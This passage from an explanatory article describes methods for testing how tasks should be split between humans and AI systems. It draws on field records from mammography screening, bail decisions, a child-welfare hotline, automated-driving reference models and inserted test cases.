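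Researchers can also randomly assign patients to different screening procedures. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system sent most mammograms to one radiologist each and the riskiest to two, and also gave the radiologists advice. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports early results for 80,033 women. The AI procedure found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for standard double reading, a difference just short of statistical significance. It also reduced the reading work by 44.3%. Each woman went through only one procedure, so the trial can't show which cancers the other would have caught or missed.

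*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a study of 463,094 women in Germany in which radiologists chose when to use the AI. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, the same difference as in Sweden. The agreement is reassuring, but the German figures alone would be weaker evidence, because radiologists who used the AI more often may have been better at finding cancer anyway, or may have used it on different kinds of mammograms.

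### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Many delegators give each case a score and send it to a person if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose the shop sends the clerk every email that scores 60 or more. Emails that score 59 and 61 should be about equally hard, but the AI answers one and the clerk answers the other. If the AI gets 72% right just below the threshold and the clerk gets 78% right just above it, the clerk is about 6 percentage points better on emails that score near 60.

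Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. Palomba and colleagues recommend it when nobody can see what the AI would have done with the cases people handled. The design assumes that each party's expected accuracy changes smoothly with the score around the threshold. A tester can find evidence against this assumption but can't prove it. It would fail, for instance, if the manager raised the scores of easy emails she wanted the clerk to have.

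They tested the method on artificial data. When the delegator gave the AI only 20% of cases, the human was about 36 points less accurate than the AI at the threshold, so too many cases were going to the human. When the AI got 60%, the human was about 49 points more accurate there, so the AI was getting too many. The whole system did best when the AI got 40% to 50% of cases, and the difference at the threshold was not statistically significant in that range. A shop could therefore use the comparison to adjust its threshold without having both parties answer the same email.

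On their four real data sets, most of the differences were too uncertain to interpret. The method mainly uses cases near the threshold, and there are often few of them. With 200 emails on each side, the shop's 6-point difference would have a margin of error of 8.5 points. The result also doesn't apply to emails that score 20 or 95, where the delegator may be making its worst mistakes.

### A court trial with some correct answers missing

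In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used records in which the correct decision was often unknown. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash bail or can be released on a signature. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment estimates risk from the person's age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns its scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation, and they analyzed 1,891 first arrests.

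In 943 of these cases, the judge decided without the recommendation, so the record contains two independent judgments for each. The table sorts these cases by what each party chose.

| Judge | Algorithm | Cases | What the outcome reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 510 | Whether both were right or both wrong |
| Release | Bail | 195 | Which of them was right |
| Bail | Release | 89 | Nothing |
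| Bail | Bail | 149 | Nothing |

If the judge released someone on a signature, the person's later behavior shows whether that was the right decision, but if the judge required bail, nobody knows what the person would have done without it. The judge and the algorithm disagreed in 284 cases, and the record shows which was right in 195 of them.

Because of the other 89 cases, researchers can only set limits on how well the algorithm would do by itself. Suppose 40 of the 195 people were arrested again. The judge was then right about 155 and the algorithm about 40, so the algorithm made 115 more errors on these cases. On the 89 unsettled cases, the algorithm could have been right every time or wrong every time. Overall, the judge would have made between 26 and 204 fewer errors than the algorithm.

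That range is 19 percentage points wide as a share of the 943 cases, but the randomization helps to narrow it. When the judge saw the recommendations, he or she set bail against a recommendation to release less often, in 70 of 948 cases, so fewer outcomes were missing. Because the two groups are alike on average, the tester can use both to reduce the width to about 15 points or less.

Comparing the judge with and without the recommendation is easier. Imagine 1,000 cases in each group. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 560 people who stay out of trouble and 140 who don't. With it, the judge releases 552 who do and 128 who don't. Let *N* be the number in each group who would stay out of trouble if released, which randomization makes the same on average. The judge then requires unneeded bail from *N* − 560 people without the recommendation and *N* − 552 with it, so the recommendation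 adds 8 cases of unneeded bail, whatever *N* is. It also leads to 12 fewer releases that end badly. Overall, it prevents 4 errors per 1,000 cases, even though nobody knows the total number of errors in either group.

In the real data, the recommendation made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. Dyevre (2026) likewise found in *Man and machine* that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The algorithm alone required unneeded bail more often than the judge did. For new violent crimes, it also made significantly more errors overall, even at the end of the range most favorable to it. A large language model in the judge's place also did worse than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data and present these findings as an illustration of the method.

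The comparison of total errors also depends on counting an unneeded bail decision and a violent crime as equally bad. Only about 5% of the cases led to a new violent crime, so equal weights favor whichever party releases more people. The judge required bail in 25% of the 943 cases and the algorithm recommended it in 36%. A court that considers violent crime far worse than unneeded bail can choose different weights under this method, and might then rank the judge and the algorithm differently.

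### A software fault at a child-welfare hotline

Deliberately giving child-welfare workers wrong risk scores would be unethical, but a software fault once caused some workers to receive them. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a hotline in Allegheny County, in the United States, where workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, most calls came with a risk score from 1 to 20. The system labeled the riskiest calls "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. The fault recorded some facts about families as zero, which made some scores wrong, though usually not by much.

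Workers investigated 66% of all calls labeled mandatory, but only 57% of those mislabeled as mandatory. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations supported these choices, since more than half of the investigated families with understated scores were accepted for services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

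The workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the scores. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so even a worker who ignored the score would have investigated more of the truly risky calls. But not all of them ignored it. For calls that a properly working model would rate as mandatory, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterward.

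The study is about advice, and full delegation would probably have gone worse, because no worker would have heard the calls the AI handled alone or checked the family's records. The fault also differs from a model's ordinary mistakes. Here workers could look up the correct facts in a database, but when a family's records are misleading, the worker and the model may both go wrong.

Selective labels also limit these records. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) explains that the outcome is available only for calls that workers chose to investigate, so nobody can count the children in danger among the other calls.

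Researchers can run a more controlled version of this test if none of the scores is known to be wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a randomized field experiment in selective US college admissions. The experiment measures how much experts' decisions depend on arbitrary choices in building the model that produces the scores.

### Real frequencies, real stakes and unforeseen failures

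Records of real use can include failures that few testers would have thought to plant, such as a fault that turns a family's history into zeros. Planted AI errors and simulated fog cover only the failures that a designer imagined. The hotline workers also knew that a wrong decision could leave a child in danger, and no online survey can reproduce those stakes. Finally, only records of real use show how often each kind of task arrives, which a tester needs to know before reweighting an enriched test set.

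Kelly and colleagues found an unforeseen failure when they put their AI into use. In late 2023 and early 2024, it read 9,266 new mammograms at 12 London sites without affecting anyone's care. At first it flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set its threshold using mammograms from about 2016, and some of the scanners and the human readers' habits had changed since then. In the older data, the AI had already flagged 10.9% of women scanned on one newer model, compared with 6.3% on its predecessor.

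After about two weeks, they raised the threshold, so the record covers 3,678 cases under one setting and 5,588 under another. For a tester, these are two different AI systems. Because the AI's scores were saved, the researchers could calculate what the old threshold would have done in later weeks. If a supplier replaces the whole model, the tester can do this only by keeping the old version or its answers. A log should therefore record which version of the AI was running for each case.

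Changing the delegator can also change what the log contains. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts only one kind of applicant, all of whom succeed. Training on those records then pushes the model to its most extreme setting, because they include no applicant it was wrong to accept. Similarly, if the shop stops sending long emails to the clerk, it will no longer learn whether he has improved at them. Continuing to send him a few at random would prevent this.

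Rare failures take a long time to accumulate in records of real use. The London test included only 73 cancers, and Kelly and colleagues estimate that checking for a difference of 5 points requires 150 to 200 cancers in each group of patients. If one refund request in 2,000 comes with a forged receipt, a shop that receives 10,000 requests a year will see about five forgeries. It may not recognize them all, so its log will probably show fewer.

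Privacy rules can also limit what testers may keep or share. The London test had approval to include women unless they opted out, and 43 did. Software replaced the participants' identifying details before sending the images to the AI. In the shop, removing names and addresses from the emails could also remove useful cues. If the manager relies on the address to spot customers whose parcels often arrive damaged, she will do worse on the cleaned emails than she does at work. The tester should collect both parties' decisions on the original emails, then calculate the manager's best possible score using only the details that remain when she chooses.

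## Generated cases, field data and ways to combine them

The refund shop's log shows how often each kind of email arrives, but it rarely shows how both the clerk and the AI would have handled the same email. A simulator provides both outcomes for every case, but the tester has to guess how often such cases occur. The table compares these two sources with the three others covered so far.

| Source | Both outcomes known? | Rare cases | Realism | Real frequencies known? | Cost | How fast it goes out of date |
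|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted simulation | Yes, after solo runs | As many as the designer can think of | Low, especially for people | No | High to build, low per case | Slowly, unless it imitates a particular AI |
| Simulated experts | Yes, including the human's exact chance of error | Plentiful | Depends on how well the errors match real ones | Only if the tasks are a random sample | Very low | When the real experts or tasks change |
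| Measured tasks | Estimated from solo runs | Few, unless someone writes more | High, but little is at stake | Only if the tasks are a random sample | High for people, low for AI | AI results with each new version, human results more slowly |
| Planted errors | AI's outcome known, human's needs an unaided group | Plentiful | Real people, possibly artificial errors | No | High, with new participants each time | When the real AI stops making such errors |
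| Field records | Usually only one | Arrive slowly | Highest | Yes | Low to keep, high to fill the gaps | With any change of AI, staff or delegator |

A tester choosing a delegation rule for a real workplace should usually start with a random sample of measured tasks, which shows how both the human and the AI do on each task and how often each outcome occurs in practice. Simulation is suited to training a delegator, which can take thousands of cases, and to testing failures too dangerous to cause on purpose. Rare but serious failures are the hardest to cover, because a random sample will contain almost none of them and invented ones may not resemble those that really happen.

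One remedy is to rerun a real event. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that real driving data contain only one outcome per episode, so its benchmark uses a simulator to replay the same traffic while one car moves differently. The benchmark's 186 cases come from 72 starting arrangements, so they give less evidence than 186 unrelated cases would.

### Replaying real events with a model driver

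To build a paired test case from a recorded traffic event, the tester replaces the original driver's reaction with a model of a human driver, which gives the human outcome. The tester then runs the automated system in the same traffic to get its outcome. The event is real, but the accuracy of the human outcome depends on the driver model.

UN Regulation 157 uses a model driver to set a legal standard for automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car within its lane and control its speed. It took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to it. In Annex 3, the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) classes a cut-in, in which another car suddenly merges in front, as "preventable" if a simulated competent and careful human driver would avoid the collision. The automated system must then avoid it too. In unpreventable cut-ins, according to *Driver models for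 the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the system can only make the crash less severe.

This classification gives the human driver's result in a paired case. If the automated system crashes in a preventable cut-in, the case is human-only and the system falls short of the standard. If the system avoids a crash in an unpreventable cut-in, the case is AI-only, and UNECE expects some cases of this kind.

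The regulation offers two driver models as guidance, and both can only brake. "Performance model 1" reacts to a cut-in as follows:

- The reaction begins when the other car's center is more than 0.375 m from the center of its lane.
- The model takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 seconds before it can brake.
- It brakes only if the cars are less than 2 seconds from colliding at their current speeds.
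- Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

"Performance model 2" anticipates a collision and brakes in proportion to the risk. Its reaction time is 0.75 seconds. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and up to 6 m/s² when the danger is critical. Because the two models brake at different times and with different force, a cut-in can be preventable under one model and unpreventable under the other.

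### How a small delay changes the label

In a simplified version of a cut-in, the other car keeps a constant speed and the driver behind brakes at full strength after a fixed delay. With closing speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking *b*, the driver avoids a collision if

gap > *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*)

The first term is how much the gap shrinks before braking starts, and the second is how much it shrinks during braking. At a closing speed of 10 m/s (36 km/h) and braking of 7.6 m/s², the second term is 6.6 m. The table shows what happens if the other car cuts in 17 m ahead.

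| Reaction time | Gap needed | Result with a 17 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 s | 15.6 m | Avoids the collision with 1.4 m to spare |
| 1.0 s | 16.6 m | Avoids the collision with 0.4 m to spare |
| 1.15 s | 18.1 m | Collides at a closing speed of 15 km/h |
| 1.3 s | 19.6 m | Collides at a closing speed of 23 km/h |

An automated system that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes equally hard needs a gap of only 11.6 m, so it avoids the collision in every row. Lengthening the human's reaction time from 1.0 to 1.15 seconds therefore turns a case where both succeed into one where only the AI does. The simplified formula leaves out the time braking takes to build up. Adding the regulation's 0.6 seconds for this raises the gap needed in the third row from 18.1 m to about 21 m.

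Drivers' reaction times vary. A driver who reacts within 1.04 seconds avoids this collision, so if reaction times were spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.4 seconds, about 40% of drivers would avoid it. In a model with a fixed 1.15-second delay, the human would fail every time. For events this close to the boundary between success and failure, the tester should run the model with a range of reaction times and record the human's probability of success.

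Differences in reaction time alone can't produce both human-only and AI-only cases. If the two parties differ in nothing else, the faster one succeeds whenever the slower one does, so the best delegator always picks the faster one. To get human-only cases, the tester needs events that the AI handles badly for another reason, such as failing to recognize that a car is about to change lanes.

### Checking the model against drivers who avoided a crash

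In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both of the regulation's models on 38 cut-ins in which a real driver had narrowly avoided a crash. The events came from a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving on public roads. The researchers replaced each driver's braking with a model's. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

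Model 1 crashed in three of those 24. It started braking later than the human in 27 of the 34 events where it reacted, with a median delay of half a second across all 34. In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways quickly, but the model's waiting time stayed the same however urgent the situation was. Model 2 had no crashes. It typically braked 0.7 seconds before the human, and more than 2 seconds before in five events.

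Each model would distort a delegation test differently. With Model 1, the tester would count the three crashes as human failures, although real people avoided them. If the automated system also crashed in those events, the tester would record them as cases where both fail, rather than cases where only the human succeeds, and would not penalize a delegator for choosing the system. Model 2 may create false cases where only the human succeeds, because it brakes at small movements that people reasonably ignore and so could avoid crashes that a careful human would not.

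The drivers were not chosen for their skill, and 66% of them were under 35. Olleja and colleagues think the group was probably average or somewhat less safe than average, so a "competent and careful" model should do at least as well. But three crashes in 24 events give only a rough failure rate, from about 3% to 32%. Because no human in the sample crashed, it can be used to detect a model that fails too often, but model 2's lack of crashes doesn't show that it is realistic. The researchers therefore also compared braking times and recommend testing such models on real crashes.

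Another weakness of replay in these simulations is that the other car always completed its original path, whatever the car behind it did. A real driver might have noticed the danger and moved back, so some of the simulated crashes might not have happened.

### Waymo's reference driver in fatal crashes

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, compares its driving system with a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) applied both to reconstructions of fatal crashes that occurred over ten years in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo first released the study in 2022, and SAE, an engineering society, published it in April 2026.

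The comparison covers 16 conflicts in which someone else did something unexpected and the Waymo car needed to brake or swerve urgently. Waymo's system avoided 12 of the crashes and NIEON avoided 10. The study also found that Waymo's system did better than NIEON on serious injury risk in every event, so it must have avoided all 10 crashes that NIEON avoided. So both avoided the crash in 10 conflicts, only Waymo's system did in 2, and neither did in 4.

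| | Waymo's system avoids the crash | Waymo's system crashes |
|---|---|---|
| **NIEON avoids the crash** | 10 | 0 |
| **NIEON crashes** | 2 | 4 |

Because none of these 16 events is a human-only case, the best delegator gives every one to the Waymo system. The events therefore support the claim that the system responds well to emergencies, but they can't show whether a delegator can recognize when to choose a person. Human-only cases may still exist, since finding none in 16 events is consistent with a true share of up to about 17%.

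Because every event was a fatal crash involving human drivers, human-only cases are less likely to appear. The records would not include an event that people handle easily but an automated system handles poorly. A better collection would add crashes that people narrowly avoided and events in which the automated system had trouble. Waymo's regular testing program does draw on such sources. Its scenarios come from human crashes and near-crashes, tests of the automated system, and experts' knowledge of the places where the system will operate (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*).

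NIEON is also a stricter standard than an ordinary driver. It never looks away from the danger, and Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no such driver exists. The program also tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps the best result, whereas a real driver has to pick one. If each maneuver had an independent 50% chance of working, at least one of the three would work 87.5% of the time.

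NIEON begins each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's system had reached, so Scanlon and colleagues measure only the emergency response. A person driving from the start might have approached faster or left a larger gap. The results therefore cover only the last few seconds of a conflict, while a delegator that chooses a driver before the trip is choosing who drives all of it.

A newer model, ReD (short for "Reference Driver"), may help with this. Waymo (2026) developed it with Delft University of Technology and introduced it in June 2026. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents the underlying research. NIEON mainly models when a person would react. ReD also simulates how a driver updates their beliefs about other road users and chooses between braking and swerving. It can slow down before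 a conflict begins, so a tester could start the human's run earlier.

ReD runs without manual annotation, so Waymo expects it could cover thousands of scenarios. The research code is available for noncommercial use, so others could repeat Olleja and colleagues' test on ReD. No one has done so yet, and ReD's greater detail is not evidence that it fails in the same events as people.

### Inserting artificial cases into live work

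Airport security tests X-ray screeners by adding fake threats to their normal work, a method called threat image projection. Software places an image of a weapon or bomb in the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether to flag the bag, then learns that the threat was artificial.

The refund shop could test its manager in a similar way. The clerk and the AI first handle a set of prepared emails in solo runs, and the tester then mixes these emails into the manager's queue. She chooses under her usual workload, believing that a real customer is waiting, but the tester knows what would happen with either choice. The software has to block the reply and any payment after she chooses. The shop should tell its staff beforehand that test emails will sometimes appear, without saying when.

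Insertion is most useful for rare failures, such as the forged receipts that the shop sees only about five times in 10,000 requests. Adding one prepared forgery for every 200 real emails provides another 50. If the success rate is near 50%, the margin of error falls from about 44 percentage points to 14.

It also makes forgeries 11 times as numerous, so about one email in 183 is now forged. A manager who keeps finding test forgeries may start to send more emails to the clerk. The tester can measure this effect by inserting test forgeries at different rates for different groups of managers and comparing how each group assigns ordinary emails. Telling the manager which emails were tests, as the airport software does, prevents her from overestimating the number of real forgeries, but it also trains her to look for the kind that the tester makes.

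Inserted emails must not be recognizable. A manager who spots them may try harder, so the test would overstate her usual performance. The problem is worse if every inserted email is an AI-only case, because she can then use an artificial look as a cue to choose the AI. The tester should therefore insert all four kinds of case, prepared in the same way. A separate group can try to pick out the inserted emails from a mixture that is half real and half inserted. If they are right much more than half the time, the inserted emails need more work.

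Editing a real case can keep most of it authentic. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) adds a hazard to part of a real road image and leaves most of the rest unchanged. An AI model reviewed the quality of 3,446 edited images and approved 3,181. The researchers then inspected 168 of the approved images, or about 5%. Each edited image comes with its original, so a tester can check whether the hazard changes the delegator's choice.

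ExceptionDrive tests automated driving planners on recorded images edited to include hazards. A hazard that the planner misses counts as a human-only case only if a person would handle it, so a delegation test would also need people's responses to the same edited scenes. Inserting hazards into what a driver sees on a real road could cause a crash, so adding generated cases to live work suits tasks that software can stop before they have any effect.

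### Setting frequencies and severity from field data

A tester can also generate the cases and use field records to weight them. Kusano and colleagues don't weight their scenarios by how often they occur. This suits their purpose of checking that the system can handle a wide range of emergencies, but it means the results can't be converted into a crash rate.

The table below shows how weighting works for a hypothetical delegator that gives control to either a human or an automated driver. The tester generates 100 cut-ins for each range of gaps and takes each range's real-world share from a log of 1,000 cut-ins.

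| Gap at the cut-in | Share of real cut-ins | Generated cases | Avoidable failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 25 m | 90% | 100 | 0 |
| 20 to 25 m | 8% | 100 | 1 |
| 15 to 20 m | 1.8% | 100 | 20 |
| Under 15 m | 0.2% | 100 | 10 |

The delegator has 31 avoidable failures in 400 generated cases, or 7.75%. Multiplying each group's failure rate by that group's share of real cut-ins gives 0.08% + 0.36% + 0.02% = 0.46%, about one-seventeenth as much. Most of that comes from gaps of 15 to 20 m, which account for only 18 of the 1,000 logged cut-ins. Because there are so few, their true share could be from about 1.0% to 2.6%, which would put the overall failure rate between 0.30% and 0.62%. The tester needs a longer log to narrow that range, because generating more cases can't do it.

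The log also has to cover enough of the year, because a tester who took the share of foggy drives from a single month could be badly wrong. In the US crash records that Fuchs and colleagues used to choose their fog settings, the five Decembers had 7,034 fog-related crashes and the five Junes had 792. The December count also varied widely between years, from 583 in 2016 to 2,700 in 2019.

Some logs miss events because of the method used to detect them. In the study that supplied Olleja and colleagues' near-crashes, most events were detected from sudden movements such as hard braking. This method would usually miss a driver who saw the danger early and slowed gently, as well as one who never noticed it and avoided a crash by luck. Frequencies from such a log describe cut-ins that made someone brake hard, so a tester shouldn't apply them to all cut-ins.

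Reports of serious incidents have a similar limit. OICA's *UN R157* (2026), a proposal from the international carmakers' association to amend Regulation 157, covers how manufacturers monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones to the authorities. Testers could use these reports to choose which severe events to generate, but to work out how often the events happen, they would also need the number of miles or trips without an incident.

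Frequencies can also depend on who is driving. In an earlier study of the Chandler crashes, Scanlon and colleagues found that Waymo's system avoided every crash in which it replaced the driver who had caused the conflict. An automated driver that causes fewer conflicts will meet a different mix of events from a human on the same roads. If the delegator chooses before the trip, the tester should estimate separate frequencies for each driver instead of using the human's for both.

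Real records can also supply realistic combinations of features. Alves and colleagues used bank applications that a program generated from an anonymized record of real ones, which protects the applicants and gives testers a million cases. Setting the frequency of each feature separately would be riskier. If forged receipts usually come with expensive items, a generator that pairs them with random items will understate the cost of the AI's failures.

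Failures should be weighted by severity, because a simple count gives a scrape and a fatal crash the same weight. In the 16 Chandler conflicts, Waymo's system had four crashes and NIEON had six, so the system had two-thirds as many. The gap was larger for serious injury risk. The system removed 93% of that risk and NIEON removed 84%, leaving 7% and 16%, so the system's remaining risk was less than half of NIEON's.

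Searching for severe cases makes weighting even more important. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) starts from recorded crashes and looks for scenarios that challenge an automated vehicle. It classes a scenario as a near-crash if the cars come within half a second of colliding but don't touch. The search produces many cases near the boundary between success and failure, where small differences between drivers matter most. Those cases will be far more common in the test than on the road, so an unweighted failure rate would be much higher than the rate on the road.

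### Testing whether results transfer

Even when generated cases are weighted well, a delegator that scores well on them may do badly at work. Researchers can check this directly by scoring the same delegators on generated and real cases and comparing the rankings. The real scores can come from emails that both parties handled, or from emails assigned to one party by coin toss. The generated cases should first be weighted to match the real case mix, because a difference in mix alone can reverse a ranking.

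Here are invented results for five delegators.

| Delegator | Success on generated cases | Success on real cases |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 84% |
| B | 86% | 85% |
| C | 83% | 80% |
| D | 79% | 81% |
| E | 74% | 75% |

Five delegators form ten pairs. Eight pairs are in the same order on both sets, but A and B swap places, and so do C and D. Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement, is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total, which here is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means there is no overall agreement. With only five delegators, random rankings would agree at least this well about 12% of the time, so the tester should include more delegators.

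The delegators should also be ones someone might use. Adding a coin toss and a rule that always picks the worse party would raise the agreement without showing whether generated cases can separate two good delegators.

The real and generated rankings can disagree by chance even when the generated cases are realistic. Both swaps in the table are between delegators whose scores on the real cases differ by only one point, which could easily be luck. To see how much luck contributes, the tester can split the real cases in half and rank the delegators on each half. If the rankings from the two halves agree no better with each other than with the generated ranking, the real data are too noisy to show a problem with the generated cases.

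The tester should compare the rankings on human-only and AI-only cases separately. The size of the scores matters too. In this example, the top three delegators average three points lower on real cases than on generated ones, so the generated scores would overstate what the shop gains from these delegators even if the ranking were perfect.

Kusano and colleagues check the automated half of a paired case by using test-track runs to confirm the performance they estimate in simulation. Olleja and colleagues check the human half by comparing driver models with real drivers. Neither study ranks delegators, whose scores depend on how the errors in the two halves coincide.

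Existing data could show whether delegation methods rank the same with simulated experts as with real ones. Alves and colleagues compared delegation methods in 300 scenarios, all with simulated analysts, but the public chest X-ray data include judgments from real experts. A tester could fit a simulated version of each expert on half of the X-rays, then rank several delegation methods on the other half, once with the simulated judgments and once with the real ones. Because the X-rays and the AI would stay the same, any difference between the rankings would come from simulating the experts or from chance.
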